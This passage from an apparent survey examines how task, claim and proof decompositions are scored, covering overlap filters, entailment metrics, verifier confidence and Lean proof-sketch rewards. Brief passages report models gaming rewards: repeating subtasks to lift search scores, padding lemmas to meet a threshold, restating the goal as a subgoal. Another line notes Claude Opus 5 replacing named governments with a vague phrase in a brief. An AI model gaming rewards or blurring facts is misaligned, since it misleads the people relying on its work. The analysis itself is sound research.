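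One response is to compare meanings instead of words. Hasson and Berant (2021), in *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, translate each BREAK step into a formal operation with its arguments. Their program removes function words, replaces synonyms with a standard word, merges certain steps that could have been one, and puts the rest in a standard order. Thus "return metal objects" matches "return objects; return #1 that are metal". On 50 examples, this method accepted 52% of a model's decompositions, while exact match accepted 40%. Neither accepted a wrong one. But the method depends on BREAK's small set of operations, and it would reject the subtraction in the cylinder example because that uses different operations.

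For free text, researchers usually turn each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and count two steps as a match if their lists are similar enough. Liu and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.85. A low threshold might match "price of 4 pens" with "price of 4 pens with discount", which would correctly accept the valid alternative in the stationery example but could also overlook a missing discount elsewhere.

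Finding the exact edit distance also takes a lot of computation, because a program may have to consider many ways of pairing the steps. The steps of two four-step graphs can be paired completely in 24 ways, and those of two ten-step graphs in more than 3.6 million. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation. Wolfson and colleagues also tried a version that allows steps to be split or merged, but computed it only for graphs of up to five steps.

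### A close match with a fatal error

A plan can also score highly despite a serious mistake. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, took correct plans with at least five steps and five arrows, broke each in a known way and told a model how to repair it. For 50 school mathematics problems, they also carried out the repaired plans and checked the answers.

In one condition, the model wrote a list of edits for a program to apply. When the repair was to add a missing step, the resulting plans were on average one edit from the correct plan, and their step descriptions had an average similarity of 0.985, but only 26.8% of the plans gave the right answer. When the repair was to merge two consecutive steps, the plans were on average 0.3 edits from the correct plan, and 37.0% gave the right answer. When the model instead rewrote the whole plan, 86.0% gave the right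 answer for each type of repair.

On the scale from the stationery example, one edit in a graph with ten or more steps and arrows gives a similarity of at least 0.9. Edit distance gives every edit the same weight, but a plan can still work with an unnecessary arrow and fail because one calculation is missing. The version used by He and colleagues also compares only the shape of the graph, so it can't detect a step that is in the right place but does the wrong thing.

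Matching the reference perfectly doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) gave small models BREAK's human-written decompositions. These helped models with little or no training on the task, but not models trained on more than a few hundred examples. Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered 59.9% of questions correctly without a decomposition and 54.8% when it answered the sub-questions one by one. In a sample of 50 errors from a model not trained on the task, 40% came from a wrong answer to an early sub-question that made later answers wrong. The decompositions may have been sound, but the models answering the sub-questions were too weak to benefit from them.

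### Several references and known structures

The most direct way to avoid penalising valid alternatives is to write several references and use the best match. In the stationery example, adding the alternative as a second reference would give it a perfect score. But writing a second graph would take about another 34 minutes for each TaskLAMA task, and there would be no way to know when the list of references was complete. Stating the assumptions, as TaskLAMA's annotators did, takes less work and reduces the number of valid answers. For example, specifying that a mattress should be cleaned with baking soda prevents a model from losing points because it chose vinegar.

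Another approach is to start from a structure and build the problem around it, so that the reference is known in advance. Researchers in program synthesis do something similar when they test models against known subprograms. MuSiQue started from sets of two to four simple questions, in which one answer leads to the next question, and people then combined each set into one hard question.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) goes further. A model first assembles a graph of tool calls, and the system lists every valid order of the calls, including those that use alternative tools. A model then turns the graph into a request that a user might make. Listing the orders solves the problem of alternatives within the available set of tools. Finally, a separate model tries to recover the dependencies from the request alone, and the benchmark keeps the task only if that model succeeds. This check removes requests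 that no longer match their graphs, but it probably also removes some sound requests whose dependencies are hard to see, which are the ones most likely to produce a spurious decomposition.

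## Scoring coverage, overlap and granularity without a reference

Most tasks have no reference decomposition, and a reference may be only one of several good decompositions. Some tests therefore use only the task and its parts. They check, for example, whether the parts cover the whole task, whether any of them repeat each other, and whether each is small enough.

### Counting shared words

The simplest test counts words. *Text Modular Networks* used one to clean its training data. A model had written several sets of sub-questions for each question, and a filter kept only those that stayed close to the original wording. Ignoring common words such as "the", it calculated three numbers:

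- θ is the number of new words in the sub-questions, divided by the number of words in the question. Words from earlier answers don't count as new.
- μ is the share of the question's words that no sub-question uses.
- ν is the number of answers that nothing later uses.

The filter kept a set if θ and μ were both below 0.3, their sum was below 0.4, and ν was 0.

In the earlier Hawaii example, "When was the 44th US President born?" led to the sub-question "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" Suppose the next sub-question is "When was Barack Obama born?" The original question has four content words: "44th", "US", "President" and "born". "Hawaii" is new, so θ is 0.25, and "US" is missing, so μ is also 0.25. Each number is within its own limit, but their sum is 0.5, so the filter rejects the set. If the first sub-question had been "Who was the 44th US President from Hawaii?", μ would have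 been 0 and the filter would have accepted the set, although Hawaii is just as irrelevant.

The filter can also miss an omission. "What is the price of 4 pens and 5 notebooks with the discount?" has six content words. If the subtasks are to price the pens, price the notebooks and find the sum, "discount" is missing and "sum" is new. The filter gives "discount" no more weight than any other word, so θ and μ are both 1/6 and the decomposition passes even though its answer is wrong.

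However, some good sub-questions need words that aren't in the original question. For example, answering how many years the services sector took to rebound requires knowing when it started "to take a dip", but that phrase counts against the decomposition.

A test could instead count only names and numbers, so that it doesn't penalize harmless rewording. This would catch the brief in which Claude Opus 5 replaced seven named governments with "willing regional partners", but it would still miss the discount.

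*Text Modular Networks* also tested how well word overlap picks the best set of sub-questions. On DROP, a set of questions that need arithmetic on facts from a paragraph, choosing by θ alone gave an F1 of 80.5, and adding a classifier raised it to 87.9. The gain was largest on questions that compare two things, where F1 rose from 58.3 to 81.0. The classifier had learned from examples which sets led to correct answers, so it could use signs of a good split that don't show up as new words.

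### Splitting a text into claims

Researchers have developed these tests furthest for fact-checking. To check a long text, a system splits it into claims and looks for evidence on each. FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

This share depends on how the text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two of the four facts are right and the score should be 50%. But if the claims are "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both are false and the score is 0%. If the only claim is that he was a mathematician, the score is 100%. When Wanner and colleagues split the same biographies in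 six ways, FActScore changed with the method.

A good set of claims has five properties:

| Property | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The text implies every claim | "Babbage was a dancer" |
| Completeness | The claims cover the whole text | No claim that he was a food critic |
| Atomicity | Each claim contains one fact | "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" |
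| No redundancy | No two claims repeat the same fact | "Babbage was a mathematician" and "Babbage worked as a mathematician" |
| Standing alone | Each claim makes sense by itself | "He was French" |

A claim is supported here if the original text states or implies it. The sentence implies that Babbage was French, so that claim is supported even though it is false. A decomposer should keep such errors so that the fact-checker can find them.

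These properties resemble the conditions for a good task decomposition, except that they don't cover dependencies between parts. A fact-checker can usually check claims in any order, but a subtask often depends on the result of another. A task decomposition could therefore score high on all five properties and still omit a dependency.

### DecompScore and DecMetrics

Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, the average number of supported claims per passage. A language model reads the original sentence and judges whether it supports each claim. On biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models, the scores ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method used to split the text. The highest score came from a prompt whose examples followed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, with each claim giving one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

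DecompScore gives finer splits higher scores but does not penalize repetition or unsupported claims. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the best score for a given passage is hard to determine and recommend also looking at the claims themselves.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a model could get a high score by paraphrasing the same facts repeatedly. (This is not the Huang who led the survey of planning methods.) DecMetrics instead uses three measures. For a text *c* split into claims *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, they are:

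completeness = *P*(the claims together support *c*)

correctness = (number of claims that *c* supports) / *n*

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

The first two use a model that estimates *entailment*, meaning whether one text implies another. The third uses the same kind of model to group claims into clusters, putting two claims together if either implies the other. *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in cluster *C*. Semantic entropy is higher when there are many distinct claims and lower when the claims overlap.

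The table shows how the measures should treat four ways to split the Babbage sentence, using natural logarithms and assuming that the models judge correctly:

| Claims | DecompScore | Completeness | Correctness | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, unsplit | 1 | High | 1 | 0 |
| The four facts | 4 | High | 1 | 1.39 |
| "Babbage was a mathematician" in four wordings | 4 | Low | 1 | 0 |
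| Ten unrelated inventions | 0 | Low | 0 | 2.30 |

DecompScore can't distinguish the good split from the four paraphrases. Semantic entropy can, but it is highest for the ten inventions, so it means little without the other two measures. The same happened in Huang's comparison, where the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest semantic entropy, at 2.62, but 24% completeness and 11% correctness. Semantic entropy also depends on how many facts the text contains, so scores for different texts aren't comparable.

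The measures are reliable only if the entailment model is accurate. Huang trained one that was 99.1% accurate on the DecMetrics test data but 72.0% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test on which the best existing model in the comparison reached 94.0%. The unsupported examples in its training data were made by leaving claims out or taking them from another part of the text, so it may have more trouble detecting subtler mistakes, such as a changed date.

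### What people found when they checked

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, used three human annotators to compare four ways of splitting text into claims. They took 25 model responses, which gave 429 sentences to annotate across the four methods. Without knowing which method had produced them, the annotators scored the claims on whether they were checkable, faithful to the source, clear, complete and free of repetition.

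All three annotators agreed on 74% to 93% of judgements, depending on the criterion. Agreement was lowest on faithfulness, which included preserving links between facts. The guidelines give the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", which loses the link between the birth and the year even though neither claim is false.

The FActScore prompt produced claims that were about as complete as those from the best methods, but it scored close to zero for avoiding repetition. Some of its claims were trivial, such as that a date is a date. The small Llama model that Magomere and colleagues trained did well on all five criteria and beat a much larger Llama model on most of them. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but the methods' names were hidden from them, which reduces the risk of bias.

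Another audit found very few mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented its source. Thirteen (3.2%) needed surrounding context to make sense, and three facts were missing from the extracted claims.

So a good model can split simple factual text almost perfectly. The responses were biographies and descriptions of things such as mountains and chemical elements, where most facts are stated outright. A model decomposing a task often has to infer unstated requirements, so its error rate may be much higher. The audit also didn't count repeated claims or check whether claims could be split further.

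### Why finer is not always better

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested how much information a claim should contain. They defined

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. (Confusingly, a higher number means a less atomic claim.) They started with single facts that people had extracted from biographies by ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. By repeatedly merging pairs, they made claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also split single facts into partly trivial claims, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*. This gave six levels, from −1 to 4.

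They then gave the claims to several *verifiers*, which are models that judge whether a claim is true. A verifier's confidence is

confidence = |*P*(true) − *P*(false)|

A verifier that assigns 90% to "true" and 10% to "false" has a confidence of 0.8. Each verifier's confidence peaked at a particular number of facts per claim. With retrieved evidence, the peak was at one fact for Llama 3 8B, two for an older Llama model, and four for a small model trained for fact-checking. Splitting claims further made the last two models less confident, even though each claim became simpler.

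Lu and colleagues used this finding to train a system that decides whether to split a claim again. Its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across verifiers, datasets and levels, so confidence seemed a reasonable substitute for accuracy when the correct labels were unknown.

However, accuracy didn't always follow when the system optimised for confidence. The table shows the average change compared with FActScore's prompt, calculated from the results for claims with two or four facts and three ways of prompting the verifier:

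| Source of the claims | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| ChatGPT | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but accuracy fell in five of the six ChatGPT comparisons. Lu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's claims were too hard for the verifier.

The way the system combines judgements may also explain part of the difference. It accepts a claim only if the verifier accepts every part, so finer splitting tends to produce more rejections. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, several methods had an identical accuracy of 83.5%, which would happen if they rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. A system that splits less would reject fewer claims, which raises accuracy when most claims are true but lowers it when most are false.

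Magomere and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Lu and colleagues' system on long chatbot responses. The system produced fewer than two claims per response on average, and recognised 94% of supported responses but only 8% of unsupported ones.

The best granularity also depends on how the parts are used. Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that detect false statements by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. One method samples more answers to the original prompt and checks whether they support the statement. It worked better on single claims than on whole sentences for all ten combinations of model and dataset. Another method turns the statement into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It worked better on whole sentences for seven of the ten combinations.

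They explain the second result with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", which is atomic but a bad input for the next step. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" is a poor test because "comedian" is also correct, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The full sentence lists all her professions, so it supports a question with one complete answer.

### Do good scores lead to better results?

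Huang's results suggest that a high score doesn't guarantee better fact-checking. A small model trained on DecMetrics reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness, but all seven fact-checkers Huang tested were less accurate with its claims than with the original, unsplit text, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. Every fact-checker did better with claims from GPT-4, which hadn't been trained on these measures, than with the small model's claims.

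Huang attributes the drop to requiring every claim to pass. If a fact-checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true text with five claims only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, even if the text was split perfectly. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the claims were bad, but it also shows that a score for the claims alone can't predict how the whole system will perform.

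Magomere and colleagues provide more favourable evidence. Their training reward combined the verifier's performance with a checklist that a model filled in for each claim. They measured results with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts:

| Training | Perplexity AI biographies | FELM (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Imitating a larger model | 71.6 | 66.4 |
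| Imitation, then verifier reward | 71.7 | 66.1 |
| Imitation, then checklist reward | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 73.2 | 67.2 |

Adding the checklist to the verifier reward improved both results by a little over one point. The checklist alone helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. On FELM, no trained version in the table beat the original prompt. The checklist seems useful as part of the reward, but the gains are small and it isn't a reliable substitute for measuring outcomes.

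### Repeated subtasks in tool search

Similar problems arise when the parts are subtasks instead of claims. A phone assistant may have to choose from a large library of tools, such as those for setting alarms or booking taxis. Some systems split the user's request into subtasks, search for tools with each one and merge the results. *PCTD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when training rewards good search results, models learn to repeat subtasks because this can improve the match.

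Their solution compares the search results with those from the original, unsplit request. Let *N*split and *N*raw be scores for how high the correct tools rank in each case. The reward is

*R* = λ₁ · max(0, *N*split − *N*raw) + λ₂ · Δ

where Δ is 1 if only the split finds every necessary tool, −1 if only the unsplit request does, and 0 otherwise. If the original request scores 0.6 and the split scores 0.8, the first term uses the gain of 0.2. A model thus earns nothing for tools that the original request would have ranked equally well.

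This doesn't fully remove the incentive to repeat subtasks, because the gain is measured against not splitting at all, not against the same split without the duplicate. If a duplicate raised the split's score from 0.8 to 0.85, the gain would rise to 0.25. The max also means that a split that ranks tools worse than the original request isn't penalized unless it loses full coverage.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second reward from a model trained to judge decomposition quality. With it, the share of repeated subtasks fell from 5.2% to 0.7% and overall performance improved. But this reward also covers logical coherence and whether each subtask is small enough, so the improvement may not all come from less repetition. It also compares each attempt with a human reference, so training still needs references, even though the search comparison doesn't.

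### When the judge shares the decomposer's mistakes

Many of these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A model can easily spot that "Babbage was a dancer" isn't in the text, but noticing that a plan omits a requirement is harder, because the judge first has to work out the requirement for itself. If a decomposer overlooks a discount because it treats the task as an ordinary shopping problem, a judge based on the same model may overlook it too.

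In Moghe and Chin's border puzzle, five copies of one model all produced the same wrong rule, so a sixth copy acting as judge might well have approved it. Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Magomere and colleagues used Llama models as the teacher, the decomposer and the judge in training. They acknowledge that the judge may have introduced bias and suggest trying other models. Their checklist also has a more basic gap. It scores whether each claim is clear, checkable and faithful, but not whether the set is complete or repetitive, so a decomposer could leave out a difficult fact without losing points. The blinded human comparison did cover completeness and repetition, so it is a valuable check on the training.

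Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a grader favoured its own output in a related setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded claims from several models, including itself, against Wikipedia. GPT-4o then regraded a sample of these claims and agreed on 89% to 92%. Agreement was no lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own claims, so there was no sign that it favoured them.

This is reassuring about self-preference, but less so about shared mistakes, since two models can agree and both be wrong. The graders also had a Wikipedia article to check each claim against. Someone judging a task decomposition usually has only the task, except in fields such as formal mathematics, where a proof checker can do part of the judging.

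## Checking decompositions of proofs by machine

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step is valid. The systems in this section all use Lean, which is both a proof checker and a programming language. The user states a theorem and then writes commands, called tactics, that build the proof (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *MechMath*). A small core program checks the result, so readers don't have to trust the person or model that wrote it. A shared library, Mathlib, provides definitions and proved theorems.

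### Proofs with gaps

In a proof, the natural subtask is a *lemma*, a smaller statement that helps to prove the theorem. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Lean warns that the work is incomplete but otherwise treats the lemma as proved. A *proof sketch* uses this to give the main argument in full while leaving the lemmas for later. Here is a sketch for the theorem that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every natural number *n*:

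```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have h1 : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  exact h2 h1
```

Each `have` line introduces a lemma. The lemma `h1` is that *n* or *n* + 1 is even, and `h2` is that if either of them is even, so is their product. The last line applies `h2` to `h1`. Lean accepts the sketch, which confirms that the two lemmas imply the theorem, although neither has a proof yet. If `h1` were missing, the last line would cause an error. Lean can therefore test whether the parts suffice for the whole before any executor starts work on them.

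### Bad sketches that Lean accepts

Suppose `h1` is instead that *n* is even, and `h2` is that if *n* is even, so is the product. These lemmas also imply the theorem, so Lean accepts the sketch, but `h1` is false for *n* = 1. Lean would also accept a sketch whose only lemma repeats the theorem, though the problem would be as hard as before.

Models make both mistakes. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, a model had to prove that *y*(π − *y*)/π ≤ sin *y* for *y* between 0 and π/2. It tried to show that the left side is at most 2*y*/π and that 2*y*/π is at most sin *y*. The second inequality is true, but the first fails at *y* = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.42 and 2*y*/π is about 0.32. Lean accepted the rest of the argument, and a language model reviewing the subgoals found the counterexample.

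*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-5 to write sketches. The paper's example is the theorem that there is a prime larger than any given number *n*. The usual proof multiplies all the primes up to *n*, adds 1, and shows that any prime divisor of the result is larger than *n*. GPT-5's sketch has five subgoals. The first two are identical and only state that the product exists. The next two concern the prime divisor. The fifth, named `conclusion`, is the theorem itself, and the main argument only cites it. If the executor can use the other four subgoals when it proves `conclusion`, it only has to combine them. Otherwise it has to prove the original theorem.

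When splitting a subgoal produces an identical subgoal, Qiu and colleagues' system counts the split as no progress and tries to prove the original subgoal again, giving up after a set number of retries. But a reworded copy of the subgoal could get past this rule.

### How Goedel-Code-Prover scores a split

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, built a score that covers false lemmas and restatements as well as sufficiency. (They are not the group that compared coding agents with and without subagents.) Their system proves that programs are correct. In their main example, a program receives a list of whole numbers in which one number occurs once and every other number occurs twice, and it has to return the one that occurs once. The theorem is that for every input *x* that meets the precondition *P*, the program's output *C*(*x*) meets the requirement *Q*:

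for all *x*, *P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*))

Li and colleagues say that models often split theorems about program correctness into lemmas that are false or no simpler than the original. They attribute this to a lack of training text, since many books and websites explain mathematical proofs but almost none explain how to prove a program correct.

When the model proposes lemmas *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ for a goal *G*, it must also write a proof that they imply *G*. Li and colleagues call this *proof reconstruction*. Lean checks the proof, which has to use every lemma.

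A tool called quickcheck then searches for counterexamples to each lemma by trying up to 1,000 random inputs. If it finds a counterexample to any lemma, the system discards the whole split. A single odd number is enough to refute "*n* is even", but the search would probably miss the only exception to "*n* is not 123,456,789", so a lemma that passes may still be false.

The last ingredient is an estimate of difficulty. *d*(*G*) is the number of operators in the goal, counting both logical ones such as "and" and "for all" and program operations such as addition or taking the length of a list. The score *S* combines all three:

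*v* = 1 if proof reconstruction succeeds and no lemma has a counterexample, otherwise 0

*d̄* = *T* · log(exp(*d*(*L*₁)/*T*) + … + exp(*d*(*L*ₖ)/*T*))

*r* = max(1 − *d̄*/*d*(*G*), 0)

*S* = *r* · *v*

Here *d̄* is the combined difficulty of the lemmas, and *r* is the reduction in difficulty. When *T* is small, *d̄* is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma. If one lemma restates the goal, *d̄* is at least *d*(*G*), so the score is 0 for any *T*.

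In the example, the goal has a difficulty of 18. Li and colleagues split it into a lemma about the number that occurs once, with a difficulty of 7, and a lemma about the other numbers, with a difficulty of 8. If *T* = 1, the combined difficulty is log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31 and the reduction is 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54. However, Li and colleagues don't state which *T* they used, and it makes a large difference:

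| *T* | Combined difficulty | Reduction | Reduction with an extra lemma of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.31 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10.99 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 14.44 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 21.37 | 0 | 0 |

At *T* = 1, the score barely penalizes padding the decomposition with an easy lemma. At *T* = 10, the same lemma removes about two thirds of the reduction, and at *T* = 20 even the original split scores 0. The two-lemma split is only an illustration; the system's actual proof used six lemmas and more than 130 lines of code.

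Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its proof took mathematicians more than three centuries. Li and colleagues tested the measure on 32 theorems that people had already split into lemmas. The reduction was positive for nine of the 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for all 18 theorems on other topics, including ten from Mathlib. They conclude that the reduction isn't a general measure of how well someone has split a mathematical proof.

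### What the checks rejected

Li and colleagues trained one small model (eight billion parameters) both to split goals and to prove lemmas. It was trained first on examples from larger models, then by reinforcement learning with *S* as the reward for splitting. To solve a problem, the system repeatedly splits the remaining goal with the most operators, stopping after 128 rounds or when another split would leave more than 32 lemmas. The model then tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

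They tested the system on three benchmarks of program-correctness theorems. The table shows how often the checks found a problem:

| Problem found | Verina | Clever | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits rejected by proof reconstruction | 59.4% | 44.9% | 52.8% |
| Runs with a counterexample to a lemma | 46.4% | 31.8% | 32.6% |

Even a model trained for this task failed to justify about half of its splits. Some may have been sound, because the model can choose good lemmas and then make a mistake in the proof that combines them. The two rows can't be added, since the first counts individual splits and the second counts whole runs, each of which can contain many splits.

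A raw version of the score also predicted which problems the system would solve. On Verina, its AUROC was 0.903, so a randomly chosen solved problem had a better score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 90% of the time. The raw version measures the difficulty of the lemmas without comparing it with that of the original goal, so an easy problem may score well even if the model splits it badly. The AUROC was also calculated across different problems, whereas a system choosing a split needs to compare splits of the same problem.

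### Swapping the decomposer and the prover

To see how much each part of the system contributed, Li and colleagues replaced the trained model with other models on Verina:

| Decomposer | Prover | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8% |

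Gemini 3 Flash solved far more problems when GPT-5.2 Pro split them first. Some of this gain may come from revision, because the full system also let Gemini revise its proofs after an error. Using the trained model as the decomposer added 3.8 or 9.6 points, depending on the prover, and using it as the prover added 4.8 or 10.6, depending on the decomposer. Better splitting and better proving therefore mattered about equally, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that the executor mattered far more on ordinary mathematics problems.

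Reinforcement learning with the score raised the share of Verina problems solved by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the number of runs. Li and colleagues trained the model this way only once, so the gain could be due to chance.

The full Goedel-Code-Prover system solved 62.0% of the 427 problems across all three benchmarks, while the best of the other provers solved 23.8%. However, the provers did not use equal amounts of computation. The others had 128 attempts at each problem, while Goedel-Code-Prover could revise every lemma up to 128 times in each of many runs. It solved 68.8% of Verina with 32 runs per problem, but only 29.1% with one. More attempts alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because two of the other provers had mostly stopped improving well before 1,024 attempts. But the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be with equal computation.

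### Seed-Prover 1.5 and its three thresholds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, used a language model instead of an operator count to judge whether a split makes a problem easier. Their system, which the Chinese company ByteDance announced in December 2025, has three parts. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, a second turns it into a Lean sketch, and a third proves the lemmas. The sketch model learns from a reward with only two values:

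*R* = 1 if *N* ≥ 3, *S*FL ≥ 0 and *S*NL ≥ 0.7, otherwise −1

*N* is the number of lemmas, *S*FL is the result of Lean's check, and *S*NL is a language model's rating of the sketch. Before the rating, a model tries to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary language. If it finds a false lemma, *S*NL is −1 and the sketch fails. Chen and colleagues found this more efficient than looking for a formal disproof.

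Some lemmas are true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean. For example, Lean defines division by zero as 0, so "*x*/*x* = 1" is false for *x* = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The instructions for the checking model therefore list such cases.

Under the instructions for rating sketches, a sketch is rejected outright if a lemma is false, trivial, circular or missing information it needs. It is also rejected for "Proof by Delegation", in which the main proof just passes its lemmas to another unproved lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem. Lean accepts such a sketch even though the argument that should combine the lemmas is missing.

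Read literally, this rule would also reject the sketch for *n*(*n* + 1), since `h2` has the same conclusion as the theorem and the last line only applies `h2` to `h1`. But `h2` is a simple fact about even numbers, so the sketch has made the problem easier. Whether delegation is a problem depends on how hard the last lemma is to prove, which the form of the sketch doesn't show.

A sketch that isn't rejected gets two ratings out of 10, one for how well it breaks up the problem and one for the value of its lemmas. The final rating is

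(0.4 · breakdown + 0.6 · lemma value) · (lemmas used / valid lemmas)

The last factor penalises lemmas that the main proof doesn't use. If a sketch gets 8 for both ratings but uses only two of its three lemmas, its final rating is 5.3. (Elsewhere, the same instructions give the two ratings equal weight.)

### Does a minimum of three lemmas encourage padding?

If two lemmas are the natural way to split a theorem, the sketch model earns −1 unless it adds a third. An unused lemma wouldn't be enough, because the threshold of 0.7 presumably means 7 out of 10, and a sketch that uses only two of three lemmas can't get more than 6.7. But the model could add a lemma that the main proof uses without needing to. In the sketch for *n*(*n* + 1), for instance, it could replace `h2` with one lemma for even *n* and another for even *n* + 1. The only harm would be a little extra proving. The rule gives the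 model no reason to add more than three lemmas, since they earn no additional reward.

Chen and colleagues' sample sketch suggests what a typical split looks like. The theorem states that a polynomial *p* that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. Two of the five lemmas contain most of the mathematics. One states that *p* can be written as *h*²*q*, where *q* is always positive, and the other states that *q* is a sum of two squares. The remaining three are routine steps that cover the case *p* = 0, multiply the squares by *h*², and restate "two squares" as "some number of squares". The main proof uses all five, but a capable prover might not have needed the routine steps as separate lemmas.

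Qiu and colleagues compare Seed-Prover 1.5 with the stronger version of MechMath on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Both systems solved the same 11 of the 12 problems, but Seed-Prover 1.5's proofs averaged 49 lemmas and MechMath's averaged 14. This difference fits the idea that the reward encourages extra lemmas but doesn't establish it, because the systems use different models and MechMath creates lemmas only where a proof attempt has failed.

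Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a set of older problems from the same competition. The part that proves lemmas solved 359 alone, with a smaller search. Chen and colleagues don't compare different rewards for the sketch model, so it is unknown how much the three-lemma rule or the rating instructions contributed.

### Repairing or abandoning a sketch

A prover may fail on a lemma because the lemma is false or because it is true but too hard. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to distinguish these cases. It pairs a general model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. If the smaller model can't prove the theorem in four attempts, the general model writes a proof sketch, which Lean checks. The general model then turns each subgoal in the sketch into a separate theorem, and Lean checks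 that these theorems imply the original one.

The smaller model gets four attempts to prove each subgoal. These come before any check for false subgoals because they take little compute and a successful proof shows that the subgoal is true. If all four attempts fail, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. If it finds a fault, the system uses this criticism to revise the sketch. Common mistakes include omitting an assumption and overlooking a Lean rule about subtraction.

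If the subgoal seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof. It gives up on any incorrect attempt longer than 30 lines, since a long failed proof suggests that the subgoal needs splitting again. The system can split subgoals up to five levels deep. If any are still unproved after that, it abandons the sketch and starts a new one.

Seed-Prover 1.5 also looks for false lemmas while it works on a problem. If it disproves a lemma, it revises the sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove the lemma, it splits the lemma further.

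Gödel's Poetry has no separate check for false subgoals. When Lean rejects a sketch, GPT-5 gets up to six attempts to correct it. If these fail, the system goes back to an earlier goal and asks for a different approach. It does the same when a chain of subgoals exceeds 20 levels. A false subgoal can pass Lean's check, so the system might keep splitting it until it reaches this limit. Without decomposition, the system solves 90.4% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Davis reports that decomposition significantly improves this result but has not yet fully measured the gain.

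MechMath starts with a complete proof attempt, replaces only the parts that cause errors with `sorry` to preserve the rest of the proof, and treats those gaps as the new subgoals. Qiu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on four Putnam problems, allowing 128 model calls for each problem. Starting over after every failure solved none of the four, and repeatedly repairing the whole proof solved three. MechMath solved all four, and took 114 minutes on the last one, compared with 518 for repeated repair. Four problems are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

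A weak general model can remove nearly all the benefit of the process. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert solved 70.0% of PutnamBench. With the open model gpt-oss-120b in the same role, it solved 13.3%, about the same as the 13.4% that the smaller model solved alone. Lean checked every sketch in both cases, but this didn't make up for the weaker model. The general model also judges subgoals and writes some of the proofs, so the difference doesn't come from splitting alone.

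### Tasks without a formal statement

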